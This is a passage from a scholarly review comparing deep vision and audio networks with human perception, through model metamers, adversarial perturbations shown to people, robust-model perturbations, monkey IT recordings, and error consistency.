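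The first experiment used five standard networks trained to recognize objects. At the time, they ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 11th and 59th on one of Brain-Score's neural benchmarks. People recognized metamers from the early layers well, but their accuracy fell with each layer and was close to chance (about 6%) by the last ones. Many of the late metamers looked like coloured noise. People's wrong answers to them showed no reliable pattern, which suggests that the images did not look even vaguely like a particular wrong object. Five more networks, trained on much larger collections of images, gave the same result.

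Hearing models failed in the same way. The researchers trained two networks to identify the word in the middle of a two-second speech clip, and 120 people across six experiments chose from 793 words. Metamers from late layers sounded like noise, so the cause of the mismatch is not specific to images.

Four networks trained without labels, by methods such as SimCLR, did little better than those trained with labels, though some had more recognizable metamers at intermediate layers. Labels are therefore not the cause of the mismatch with human perception. Training methods like SimCLR directly teach a network to be invariant to certain alterations of a photograph, but the networks evidently learn many other invariances as well.

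Networks rely on texture more than people do, but that also doesn't explain, at least on its own, why people have trouble recognizing the networks' metamers. Geirhos and colleagues had shown that training on repainted photographs makes a network rely more on shape. The metamers of two networks trained this way were just as hard to recognize as those of ordinary networks.

### What helped, and what it left

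Adversarial training did the most to make metamers recognizable to people. Feather and colleagues tested five vision models trained this way, and people recognized the metamers of every one significantly better than those of the matching standard model. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. In every model, however, metamers from the late layers were still harder to recognize than natural photographs. The test also makes metamers seem more recognizable than they are, because people chose among 16 icons, and a vague shape with wings may be enough to pick the bird.

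Adversarial training teaches a model to ignore tiny perturbations, as people do. Metamers expose invariances that people don't share, and a model could keep all of these after the training, so it wasn't obvious beforehand that the training would help. Across 26 vision models, robustness and metamer recognizability were correlated at 0.73, but most of this came from the gap between the robust models as a group and the rest. Among 25 robust models, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. A sample of 25 can easily miss a moderate relationship, so the degree of robustness may still matter somewhat, but the more robust of two robust models won't reliably have the more recognizable metamers.

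A comparison of two variants of AlexNet, an early image classifier, shows the same thing more clearly. Networks shrink their internal maps by keeping only some of the values. Detail too fine for the remaining values to capture can then appear as a false coarse pattern, an effect called aliasing, which also makes striped shirts shimmer on television. One variant, LowpassAlexNet, reduced aliasing by smoothing each map before shrinking it. The other, VOneAlexNet, had a first stage modelled on cortical area V1, with fixed edge filters and noise added during training. Both withstood adversarial perturbations about equally well, and better than the original AlexNet. But LowpassAlexNet's metamers were much more recognizable than VOneAlexNet's, especially at the intermediate layers. At the final layers, LowpassAlexNet improved little.

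Neural benchmarks did not identify the better models either. The researchers compared the Brain-Score results of 26 vision models with the recognizability of metamers from the same layers. The correlations for V4 and IT were modest and not significant after correction for multiple tests, although the data were reliable enough to allow a correlation of up to 0.92 for IT. The neural scores were fairly similar across models and did not capture most of the variation in metamer recognizability. For the hearing models, metamer recognizability had a correlation of −0.06 with how well the models predicted fMRI responses across auditory cortex. In one region that responds to speech, the correlation was 0.58, just short of significance.

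This fits the earlier derivation, which rules out extra invariances in a model only if the map to the brain is perfect on all images. The mismatch is a different fault from the surplus features that reverse predictivity reveals, though the same network can have both. An unrecognizable metamer means the model has lost information people need to recognize the image.

### Each model ignores different things

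The invariances that models have and people lack seem to be mostly specific to individual networks rather than shared by all of them. Feather and colleagues tested this by showing each model's metamers to all the other models. Other networks generally failed to recognize metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50, just as people did. Across 219 layers of the vision models and 144 layers of the hearing models, the metamers that other models recognized were largely the ones that people recognized.

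The comparison also suggests that adversarial training removes some of a model's peculiar invariances rather than replacing them with others. Other networks recognized the metamers of robust models better than those of standard ones. If the training had only replaced the invariances, both kinds of metamer should have been equally hard to recognize.

Robust models still have failures of their own. Reznik and colleagues built pictures to make pairs of robust classifiers disagree. Each of the four classifiers predicted people's choices better than chance on pictures made for other pairs, but not on pictures made for pairs that included it. This contrast follows partly from how the pictures were designed, but a picture that exposes one robust model's error does not generally expose the same error in the others.

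Each person's visual system might also discard its own set of details. If so, the unrecognizable metamers would show only that networks, like people, have individual invariances. Nobody can rule this out directly, because making a metamer requires access to the activity and connections of the whole system. Feather and colleagues reply that adversarial training and reduced aliasing made networks' peculiar invariances much weaker, so a recognition system need not have them. This shows that such invariances are partly avoidable, but not that people avoid them. Some researchers are now trying to work around the lack of access. *MAME*, for instance, describes a search for metamers that uses people's perceptual responses as feedback.

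Another possible explanation for the mismatch is that the brain keeps information about an object's position, pose and lighting, but represents each separately from the object's identity, as DiCarlo and colleagues' account of flattened surfaces suggests. A later stage could then recognize a cat under any lighting, even though information about the lighting was still available. If so, a network trained only to name objects discards too much information, and training it on several tasks at once might help. Feather and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it.

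### How much depends on the search

Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, object that the verdict on a model depends on how the images are made. A layer that ignores a lot has an enormous number of metamers, and a search finds only a few of them. The researchers wrote the goal of the search as

loss = ‖g(x_t) − g(x)‖ / ‖g(x_t)‖ + λR(x)

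where x_t is the photograph, x is the synthesized image, g gives the layer's activity, and R is an extra goal with weight λ. Feather and colleagues' main experiments had no extra goal. Many researchers who visualize networks do add one, usually a penalty on fine-grained noise, so that the images look more natural. Nanda and colleagues also tried the reverse, rewarding images that looked as different from the photograph as possible.

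They measured how different two images looked with LPIPS, a standard formula that compares activity in another network, adjusted to fit human judgments of similarity. A synthesized image counted as a success if LPIPS put it closer to the photograph than to the noise from which the search had started. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the success rates were:

| Extra goal in the search | Standard model | Robust model |
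|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 51% |
| Look natural | 16% | 46% |
| Look different from the photograph | 0% | 14% |

The choice of goal matters, but it weakens the main finding much less than it might seem to. A model shares people's invariances only if people recognize all of its metamers. Finding some that they recognize proves little, because the original photograph is always one of them, and a search that favours natural-looking images moves towards it. A single metamer that people clearly fail to recognize is evidence of a mismatch, whichever search produced it. The third row, if it is right, is further evidence against the models, because it means that even robust ones have many metamers that look nothing like the original.

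The third row is also the weakest evidence in the table. The search was rewarded for a large LPIPS distance, and the results were then scored with LPIPS. An image can therefore score badly by exploiting a flaw in LPIPS, itself a neural network, even if people would see the resemblance. Nanda and colleagues surveyed people only about images made without an extra goal. On those images, LPIPS ranked the models in much the same order as people did but scored the robust ones far too low. People matched 99.5% of the robust ResNet-50's images to the photograph, while LPIPS matched about 54%. The published examples include images from the third search that look nothing like their targets, so the effect is not purely an artefact, but its size for human viewers is unknown.

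The 99.5% score is much higher than the results of Feather and colleagues for robust models, but it came from an easier task. Participants only had to say whether an image looked more like a given photograph or random noise, so a blurry image with roughly the right colours would count as a match even if nobody could tell what it showed. On the same task, people matched only about 5% of the standard ResNet-50's images to the photograph, so both studies found that adversarial training brings a large improvement.

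Feather and colleagues also tested the objection by adding a smoothness penalty to the search for AlexNet's metamers. People recognized the resulting images more often, but still less often than metamers generated without the penalty from an adversarially trained AlexNet. The smoother images also tended to match the layer's activity less closely, so people may have recognized them more often partly because they were less exact metamers.

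The objection does undermine any precise ranking of models. If people recognize 40% of one model's metamers and 50% of another's, the difference might reflect which images the search happened to find. Architecture adds to the uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, people matched 96% of images from a robust ResNet-18 to their originals, but only 39% of those from a robust VGG16, although the two networks were about equally accurate and robust.

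### A search without gradients

In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) use a newer method that searches without calculating gradients. They look for images that keep one output unit, such as the unit for "cup", nearly as active as before while changing the activity of an earlier stage as much as possible. They call these two goals squeezing and stretching. The method generates a batch of images, keeps the ones that meet both goals best, varies them and repeats. An image generator trained on naturalistic pictures produces the images from lists of 4,096 numbers, so they never become pure static.

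For a robust ResNet-50, stretching an image's pixels mostly changed its brightness and contrast. Stretching a middle layer changed texture and colour, and stretching a deep layer changed the viewpoint or produced several copies of the object. The unit's response fell somewhat, by about a third on average in the pixel condition, so the unit tolerated these images but did not treat them as strictly identical.

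Twenty-five people then sorted such images, made from natural photographs, into 12 categories. They recognized the robust network's images better than the standard network's at every stage of stretching. This advantage shrank when the stretching took place in deeper layers, because the robust network's images became harder to recognize and the standard network's became easier. Tausani and colleagues conclude that this kind of adversarial training brings a network's invariances closer to people's at the level of pixels, but not for more abstract properties.

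That conclusion depends on the type of robustness. The network in the human experiment was trained to resist perturbations limited in overall size. A second network was trained to resist perturbations limited at each pixel, and its images stayed recognizable, or became more so, as the stretching moved deeper into the network. Other robust networks, rather than people, judged these images, though such networks' answers had closely tracked human answers in the first experiment.

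The study supports the metamer results where the two overlap, and it partly answers Nanda and colleagues. Its images come from a generator that favours natural appearance and a search that works on different principles, yet robust networks still do better than standard ones and still fall short. The trends with depth can't be compared directly, because two images agree at the chosen layer in a metamer experiment but differ most there in this one. The method needs only a unit's responses, so researchers could also use it on living neurons. The results barely changed when it used only a small sample of the units in the stretched layer.

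Models' and people's judgments agree more on images that are close to ordinary ones. In *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026), people judged whether a generated scene looked the same as the original. They answered "same" more often when the two were more similar in a network chosen for its resemblance to the brain, whether similarity was measured in early, middle or late layers. Distances between images inside such a network therefore carry information about what people notice. Metamers made from noise show that the agreement breaks down when the search for matching images isn't limited to realistic ones.

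### Robustness that goes too far

Adversarial training can also create an invariance that people lack. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) pointed out that a classifier can fail by ignoring a change that matters as well as by reacting to one that doesn't. A robust model learns to give the same answer for every image within a distance epsilon of the original. If an image within that distance shows something else, the model learns to misclassify it.

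Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found such images among handwritten digits. For each digit, a program searched for the most similar example of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and then changed the original to look more like it without exceeding the limit. The researchers also made some images by hand. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who labelled the image agreed on a new digit. With the limit, epsilon, set at 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, 37% of the automatic changes and 88% of the handmade ones succeeded.

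One model was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of test digits under any change within this limit. It agreed with people on 60% of the automatic images and 12% of the handmade ones, close to the 63% and 12% of images on which people had not clearly switched to a new digit. The guarantee caused the disagreement, because it held the model to its original answer even when people saw a different digit. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an earlier study with 40 human labellers, had found the same pattern across several models, with the more robust ones agreeing with people less often on images of this kind.

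This seems to contradict the finding that robust models have more recognizable metamers, but the perturbations differ greatly in size. A limit of 0.4 is 102 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, while the robust ImageNet models Reznik and colleagues tested were trained with a limit of 4 steps. Four steps can't turn a photographed cat into a dog, so at that size the training mostly teaches an invariance that people share. Tramèr and colleagues expect the conflict to appear in photographs too, once models become robust to much larger changes. A better measure of distance would avoid the conflict, but they prove that building one that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as solving the classification task.

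Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, makes much larger changes to images without changing the model's label. The method starts with a photograph that the model labels correctly and alters its pixels by at least a set amount while preserving that label. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 remained 100% accurate, with nearly full confidence, on images that looked like coloured noise.

Most of Borji's evidence that people would fail on these images comes from tests on other models, not on people. A second network, which wasn't used to make the images, got 48.5% of them right when they were changed the most. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, got 24%. On larger photographs from ten ImageNet categories, CLIP's accuracy fell to 33% while the attacked network stayed at 100%. The metamer experiments showed that other networks often fail where people do, so these models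 are reasonable stand-ins, but their scores can't establish how large the gap is between people and the attacked network.

The paper includes a pilot with five people, who made 260 judgments about the CIFAR-10 images. They were right 85% of the time on unaltered pictures. At the largest change, which only 12 judgments covered, they were right 8% of the time and usually answered that they couldn't tell. People did no better with ordinary random noise of the same size, so their failure is unsurprising. The model, unusually, still gave the correct label with full confidence.

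Adversarial training didn't prevent this, since a robust version of the network, with 45% accuracy under ordinary attacks, also kept its label on every image. But this shows only that the label survived a change of the required size. Images made for a robust model could change that much and still be recognizable to people, for example if the change was mostly in brightness, so the result doesn't conflict with the metamer experiments.

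Borji's images are also not metamers in the strict sense. Their activity in ResNet-18's inner layers was far from that of normal images, although the network's final answer did not reflect the difference. A detector that measured this distance flagged all of them, though an attacker who knew about the detector could evade it.

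## Adversarial images shown to people, briefly and without a time limit

Metamers reveal image changes that people notice but that don't affect a model's output. Adversarial perturbations seem to do the reverse, changing a model's output while people appear unaffected. If people really are unaffected, each perturbation reveals a sensitivity that the model has and people lack. For several years researchers assumed, without thorough testing, that people were unaffected. A weak effect on people would have been easy to miss, because a person who sees a cat with a faint pattern over it still says "cat".

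### Cats pushed towards dogs

An attacker normally needs access to a system's connections to compute an adversarial perturbation, and nobody has that access to a human brain. But perturbations often transfer between networks, and an image that fools five networks at once is more likely to fool a sixth than an image made for only one. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) therefore attacked ten ImageNet classifiers together to make images that might also transfer to the human visual system.

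For each photograph, a program searched for the change that minimised

loss = −log P(target)

where the target is a wrong category and P combines the ten networks' probabilities for it by taking their geometric mean. A geometric mean is close to zero if any one of its terms is, so a change that fooled only some of the networks scored badly.

The human eye resolves fine detail only near the centre of gaze, so a perturbation that relied on fine detail at the edge of a picture could not affect a person. The researchers therefore passed each picture through a simulated retina before it reached the networks. The simulated retina blurred the picture more with distance from the centre, by an amount based on measurements of macaque vision and the distance between the viewer and the screen. This kept the search for perturbations from favouring changes that the eye could not pick up.

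The photographs showed cats or dogs, spiders or snakes, and broccoli or cabbage. The program altered each cat photograph towards "dog" and each dog photograph towards "cat", and likewise for the other two pairs, with an epsilon of 32. Changes of that size are visible on a screen, but people with unlimited time generally still name the original object. The researchers kept only images that fooled all ten networks. These images also fooled two networks not used in the attack 57 to 89% of the time, although one of the two had been adversarially trained.

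Thirty-eight people each sat 61 centimetres from a screen and looked at a cross. A picture then appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten 20-millisecond frames of random black-and-white noise. Each person pressed one of two buttons to say what the picture had shown.

A drop in accuracy would not be enough to show that the perturbations worked on people as they do on networks, because any noise makes a picture harder to see. As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it. The flipped version has the same contrast and texture, but its parts no longer line up with the parts of the animal, and it changed the two further networks' answers on at most 1.5% of images. Most people did worse with the upright perturbation:

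| Pair | People tested | Less accurate than on unaltered photographs | Less accurate than with the flipped perturbation | Significance of the average difference from flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 | p < 0.001 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 | p = 0.05 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 | p < 0.001 |

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) uses the same data for its experiment with brief images, as its data statement confirms, so the two papers report one experiment, not an original and a replication. In the 2023 analysis, people's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher on the adversarial images than on the flipped control. The ten networks in the attack misclassified every adversarial image.

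The 2018 study also included a condition in which both answers were wrong. People might see an aeroplane, perturbed towards either "cat" or "dog" with an epsilon of 40, and have to choose between cat and dog. If the perturbation only hid the aeroplane, the choices should split evenly. In all three groups, people chose the targeted category significantly more than half the time. The effect was largest for spiders and snakes, smaller for cats and dogs, and smallest for the vegetables. It was significant when people answered quickly but not in the slowest third of responses. This condition is stronger evidence than the error rates because it shows that the perturbation pushed people towards a particular wrong answer.

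### Why the pictures were so brief

Short exposures make small effects measurable. Suppose a person decides between "cat" and "dog" by adding up noisy evidence, and that the evidence favours "cat" by d units on average, where one unit is the standard deviation of the noise. The person answers correctly whenever the total comes out above zero, so

accuracy = Φ(d)

where Φ(d) is the share of a bell curve that lies below d. With plenty of time, d might be 3, and accuracy is 99.9%. A perturbation that takes away 0.3 units lowers it to 99.7%, or about one extra error in 500 trials, which an experiment of ordinary size would miss. If a brief glimpse yields a d of only 0.8, the same perturbation lowers accuracy from 79% to 69%, or ten extra errors in every 100 trials.

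A short exposure also makes human vision work more like the attacked networks, in which signals pass in one direction only. The visual cortex has many more feedback connections than forward ones. The picture lasted 63 milliseconds, so the noise frames had already replaced it by the time much of IT cortex was active, at about 100 milliseconds. The first sweep of signals got through, but later feedback had to compete with signals from the noise.

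The result therefore applies to fast perception and may not carry over to considered judgment. Participants often mistook one perturbed image of a spider for a snake in the brief display, but when the researchers later emailed the image to 13 participants, far fewer made the mistake. Elsayed and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Feedback in the brain may make people more robust when they have time to look, or people with unlimited time may still be vulnerable to other perturbations, which a search using networks without feedback does not find.

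### Two pictures and no time limit

The effect does not depend entirely on brief viewing. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog task with 50 people who could look for as long as they liked. Participants made errors on 13.5% of the perturbed images and 8.9% of the controls, in which the perturbation was flipped. But at an epsilon of 32, the upright perturbation may have covered the parts of the animal that distinguish a cat from a dog, which the flipped one would mostly miss.

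Three further experiments avoided this problem by using much smaller perturbations, with epsilons of 2, 4, 8 and 16, and a more sensitive question. Each participant saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they wanted, and chose the one that looked more like a cat, for example. Participants couldn't choose based on the photograph's real content, since both versions shared it. The researchers used six accurate ImageNet classifiers to generate the perturbations, which they designed to survive rotation, shifting and resizing because participants were using their own computers.

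In Experiment 2, 389 people compared two versions of a cat picture, one of which the networks scored as more cat-like. They picked that version 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance. But the perturbations might have sharpened that version and blurred the other, which would also make it look more like a cat.

Experiment 3 used photographs that did not show cats, each in two versions. One version had a perturbation towards "cat", and the other had the mirror image of that perturbation. The 396 participants chose the first version 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. In a separate test, the first version looked more distorted, but distortion did not explain people's choices.

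Experiment 4 is the most convincing of the three. It showed people two versions of an image, one altered towards a category such as "cat" and the other towards a second category such as "truck", and asked about both categories using the same pair. Someone who always chose the sharper or stranger picture would give the same answer to both questions and score exactly 50%. The 389 participants scored 5 to 7 points above that. The experiment's weakness is that the questions sound absurd. For example, people had to say which of two omelettes looked more like a cat.

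In Experiment 4, even perturbations with an epsilon of 2 reliably affected people's choices, which followed the perturbation on 52% of trials. A network not used to make the perturbations followed them on 85.3% of trials, more than ten times as far from chance as people were. Inattentive participants may have pulled the human figure towards 50%, but the researchers consider this a minor factor and had already excluded people who failed trials with an obvious answer.

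The effect on individual images varied in a roughly bell-shaped way, as a weak general influence would produce, so the two percentage points did not come from a few unusual images. People made few mistakes when they had to name single images, even at an epsilon of 16, which suggests that the perturbations did not change what they thought they were looking at. A network's response to an image only weakly predicted how much that image would sway people, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.29.

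### Networks less like the brain did no worse

One explanation for the shared susceptibility is that the networks resemble the visual system in structure. Convolutional networks, the standard kind for most of the 2010s, apply the same small filters across the image and build larger patterns layer by layer. Their designers took this arrangement from the visual cortex. Self-attention networks, by contrast, came from language processing. They divide an image into patches and process each one using information from all the others, however distant, which is unlike anything in early vision.

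Veerabadran and colleagues trained both kinds of network on the same photographs, to nearly the same accuracy (86.3% and 86.6%). In a version of Experiment 4, perturbations from the convolutional networks swayed people by 1.5 points and those from the self-attention networks by 2.5 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers then showed 396 people pairs of images made from the same photograph, one with each kind of perturbation, aimed at the same wrong category and with an epsilon of 16. People chose the self-attention version as looking more like that category about 60 to 63% of the time.

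If anatomical resemblance caused the shared susceptibility, the convolutional networks should have produced the more effective images. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that the more likely cause is subtle statistical regularities in natural images, which people and both kinds of network have learned. The self-attention networks relied somewhat more on shape, following it in 46.9% of decisions on repainted objects, compared with 41.7% for the convolutional networks. Their perturbations also contained more edges, and people tended to prefer the perturbation with stronger edges (a correlation of 0.16).

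The comparison counts against the idea that local filters, the best-known feature borrowed from the visual cortex, make a network's weaknesses human-like. It doesn't rule out other anatomical explanations, because both kinds of network process an image in a fixed series of stages, as the ventral stream does, and the experiment did not vary that. The later study also did not detect a reliable benefit from the simulated retina, which Elsayed and colleagues had suspected was important for transfer to people.

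### Guessing the machine's label

Some adversarial images are patterns of stripes, blobs or static, rather than altered photographs, that a network confidently labels as a baseball or an armadillo. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people could guess the network's label. They ran eight experiments with 1,800 participants in total, using images from several published attacks. In the simplest experiment, people saw one of 48 abstract patterns with the network's label and a random one, and chose the network's label 74% of the time. In harder versions, they chose between the network's first and second choices, or among all 48 labels. The results were almost the same when people were asked "What is this?" instead of being asked to guess the machine's answer.

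Zhou and Firestone concluded that people and networks associate some of the same features with the same labels. Their main measure was the share of participants who agreed with the network more often than chance, which ranged from 81 to 98%. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this measure counts how many people beat chance, however narrowly, and does not show how often they agreed. With 48 labels and 48 trials, someone guessing at random would get one match on average. Anyone with two or more matches counted as agreeing with the network, and so did half of those with exactly one. If every participant guessed at random, 26% would get two or more matches and 37% exactly one, so about 45% would count as agreeing with the network.

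Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average agreement from the original data:

| Images and choice | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, 48 labels, guess the machine's | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Abstract patterns, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10% | 2% |
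| Static, one of eight images to match a label | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Handwritten digits with altered pixels | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise in one corner | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Objects with an adversarial surface texture | 83% | 60% | 50% |

All 335 participants who chose among 48 labels agreed with the network on fewer than half the trials. Agreement also varied widely across images. A few images plainly depicted their label, such as one that looked like a chain-link fence, but agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48.

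The critics suspected that people were using crude cues such as colour to eliminate unlikely labels. For example, one pattern that the network labelled a volcano contained a fluorescent orange curve, which makes "volcano" an easy guess when the other labels are random. The critics chose ten such images and gave each one three alternative labels that shared its obvious features. For the volcano, these were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People's agreement with the network fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The network had assigned its labels with more than 99% confidence from among 1,000 categories, including all of these alternatives.

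They also found images on which people and networks did not agree. On new static-like images made to fool two ImageNet networks, people performed at chance overall and not significantly better on any single image. Images that fooled at least nine out of ten networks were no easier for people to decipher. Two networks gave those images the same label more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person did so only about 10% of the time.

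The researchers chose the rival labels because they suited the images, which was bound to lower people's agreement with the network. Zhou and Firestone's comparison of the network's first and second choices is less affected by this problem, and people still favoured the first choice 62% of the time. But when a network is over 99% sure of "volcano", every other label has a probability below 1%, so its second choice need not be the label that would tempt a person most. The results with the rival labels show that the features people found in these images helped them narrow down the options but rarely let them settle on one. The network used something more specific, which people either could not see or did not connect with the label.

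Zhou and Firestone did not test photographs with tiny changes to every pixel, such as the panda that a network labels as a gibbon. They doubted that anyone could see the gibbon, and suggested that the reason might be the eye's limited resolution rather than the way people recognise objects. Veerabadran and colleagues later tested perturbations of this kind and found the two-point effect. Limited eyesight can't explain the whole gap, because Dujmović and colleagues point out that networks also fail after changes of colour or pose that anyone can see.

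A cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. Zhou and Firestone point out that a classifier's output can't capture this distinction, because the classifier must always choose a label from its list. Their participants also had to choose from the options given, as did the people who picked the more cat-like omelette. These experiments therefore measured agreement about what an image resembles, which is weaker than agreement about what it is recognized as.

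### Perturbations from robust models

These perturbations and patterns had at most a modest effect on what people saw, and few came from robust models. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared perturbations from a standard ResNet-50 with perturbations from robust versions of the same network, which differed only in how much adversarial training they had received.

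Gaziv and colleagues limited the length of a perturbation (the square root of its summed squared changes) instead of the change to each pixel, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. If every value in an image changes by the full epsilon, the two measures are related by

length = (ε / 255) × √N

where N is the number of values in the image, here 150,528. The square root of N is about 388, which is also the greatest possible distance between two images. An epsilon of 2 therefore corresponds to a length of at most 3, an epsilon of 16 to 24, and an epsilon of 32 to 49. Two ordinary ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart.

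People saw each image for 200 milliseconds, with no noise afterwards, and chose among nine categories such as dog, bird and crab. Perturbations from the standard network hardly affected their answers at any length up to 30. With perturbations of length 30 from a robust network, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original photograph. When the researchers targeted a particular wrong category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. In follow-up experiments, the disruption was similar at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so the effect doesn't depend on very brief viewing.

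Perturbation size does not explain the contrast with the earlier experiments. The perturbations in Elsayed and colleagues' briefly shown images had lengths of up to 49 and raised error rates by only a few points. In the experiments without a time limit, the largest perturbations had lengths of up to 24, and people still named those images correctly most of the time. Tasks and limits differed between the studies, but Gaziv and colleagues' own comparison held the task, photographs, architecture and perturbation length constant, so the change in people's answers can be attributed to the adversarial training.

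The network most effective at disrupting people's answers had been trained against perturbations of length 3. One trained at length 1 had much less influence on people, and one trained at length 10 needed larger changes to disrupt their answers as much as the length-3 network did, so more adversarial training was not always better. People were still more stable than the models. Disrupting their answers took perturbations about twice as large as those that equally disrupted a second robust network, trained in the same way from a different random start.

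It is debatable whether perturbations of length 30 fool people or simply change what the picture shows. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, note that above a length of about 20, anyone can change people's answers without a model by pasting in part of another object. A person who answers "dog" because a dog's face has appeared in the picture is not making a mistake. But blending in a real photograph of the target category, with a change of the same length, had no effect on people's answers, so the robust network was supplying information about which changes affect them. Either way, the result shows that the robust network and people respond to many of the same changes.

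*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) provides some informal evidence of this at smaller perturbation sizes. It reports that attacks with an epsilon of 8 on a classifier designed for robustness fairly often changed what a human viewer saw as well. This observation comes from looking at examples, not from a controlled experiment.

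### Neurons that react to changes people barely see

Gaziv and colleagues had reason to expect such an effect, because Guo and colleagues had already found that neurons in monkeys are surprisingly sensitive to small perturbations. Guo's group recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's IT cortex over six days. Each day they fitted a robust network to the recorded responses, used it to compute the image perturbation that should change each site's activity most, and showed the monkey the perturbed images. They then used the new recordings to improve the network for the next day.

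The researchers compared neurons with network units by dividing the largest change in each one's response by the normal variation in its responses across photographs. The neurons were about ten times less sensitive than the units of a standard ResNet-50, as one would expect if human vision is more stable than ordinary networks. But they were slightly more sensitive than the units of robust networks. The gap with robust networks could be larger than measured, because the researchers could compute the worst perturbation exactly for a network but only estimate it for a neuron.

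The neurons responded measurably to perturbations of length 1, which is less than the 1.73 produced by turning a single pixel from black to white. When 50 people tried to tell images with perturbations of length 1 from the originals, they were right 51% of the time, where chance was 50%. Perturbations of about 2.5 to 4 were enough to make a neural site respond to an image from its least favoured category as strongly as to one from its favourite. At a length of 10, the response averaged 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the favourite categories, although the images usually still looked nothing like those categories.

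The main perturbations in McNeal and Ratan Murty's fMRI study had a length of 5, which is within the range where Guo and colleagues saw single recording sites react. The responses of whole brain regions could still be as stable as McNeal and Ratan Murty assumed, because a voxel averages over many neurons, and a perturbation aimed at one recording site might barely change that average.

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, steered several sites at once. On the first day, they recorded from about ten IT sites in a monkey while it viewed at least 10,000 photographs. Overnight, they fitted a robust ResNet-50 to those sites and used it to alter new photographs to produce a chosen pattern of activity, such as raising one site while leaving the rest alone. They tested the altered photographs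 the next day. In an example with seven sites, the three targeted ones rose by 5.4, 3.8 and 3.5 standard deviations of their normal responses. A site's usual range, from lowest to highest, is about 4 standard deviations.

Across four experiments with more complicated targets, activity shifted by an average of 2.7 standard deviations in the intended direction, about 2.6 times the unintended shift. The model predicted fairly well which directions would be easiest to push, but overestimated how far the activity would move. The method also worked when the monkeys saw rapid sequences of image crops that imitated natural eye movements. The researchers could barely see the alterations, but they did not test what people or monkeys perceived.

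If large shifts in IT activity can leave perception almost unchanged, later stages must discard or correct some of that activity. Guo and colleagues raise this possibility, along with the alternative that perception is less stable than it seems, which the experiments with robust perturbations partly support. If the first explanation is right, brain-like activity is not enough to give a model human-like invariances. Even a model that reproduced every IT response exactly would need a human-like readout to ignore these alterations as people do. However, the evidence covers only a few dozen sites, and IT has roughly ten million neurons, so the activity of the whole population may be much more stable than that of any small part.

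### What a shared susceptibility implies

Gaziv and colleagues estimate that random perturbations up to a length of about 30 rarely change what people call a picture. When a perturbation within that limit, computed entirely from networks, moves people towards the category its designers chose, the effect is unlikely to be a coincidence. The networks must be responding to some features that people also use to categorise pictures.

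The two can share a feature and still give it very different weight. Suppose the evidence for "dog" is

p × shape + q × fine texture

with p = 10 and q = 1 for a person, and p = 1 and q = 10 for a standard network. A perturbation that raises fine texture by one unit moves the network's total by 10 and the person's by 1. Both move towards "dog", but only the network is likely to change its answer. The gap between 85.3% and 52% is what one would expect from weights like these. Adversarial training discourages a network from relying on features that tiny changes can alter, which would bring its weights closer to a person's and could explain why robust networks find changes that people respond to strongly.

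These experiments can only find changes to which a network responds. They miss changes that matter to people but don't affect the network, and the metamers of robust models show that many such changes exist. The experiments also test the effect of pushing a picture across a category boundary, rather than where that boundary lies. Robust models and people can both be sensitive to a push towards "dog" but still classify different unperturbed animals as dogs.

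## Whether models make the same mistakes as people

If a model and a person draw the boundary between dogs and wolves in the same place, they should misjudge the same animals. Their correct answers are much weaker evidence of a shared boundary, because competent observers will call an ordinary dog a dog even if their boundaries differ. Researchers therefore compare errors, usually on images hard enough to cause many of them.

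A model can fail on images that people find easy, or be right where people are wrong, for example because an optical illusion doesn't affect it. It can also give wrong answers that people would not give even when guessing. Most of the studies below found more than one of these mismatches.

### Equal accuracy is not agreement

Suppose a person and a model each name 180 of 200 pictures correctly. Both are 90% accurate, but they may have missed the same 20 pictures or 20 entirely different ones. Counting how often they are both right or both wrong doesn't show whether they make the same mistakes, because accurate observers agree most of the time even if their errors are unrelated. In this example, with unrelated errors, they would both be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pictures and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance.

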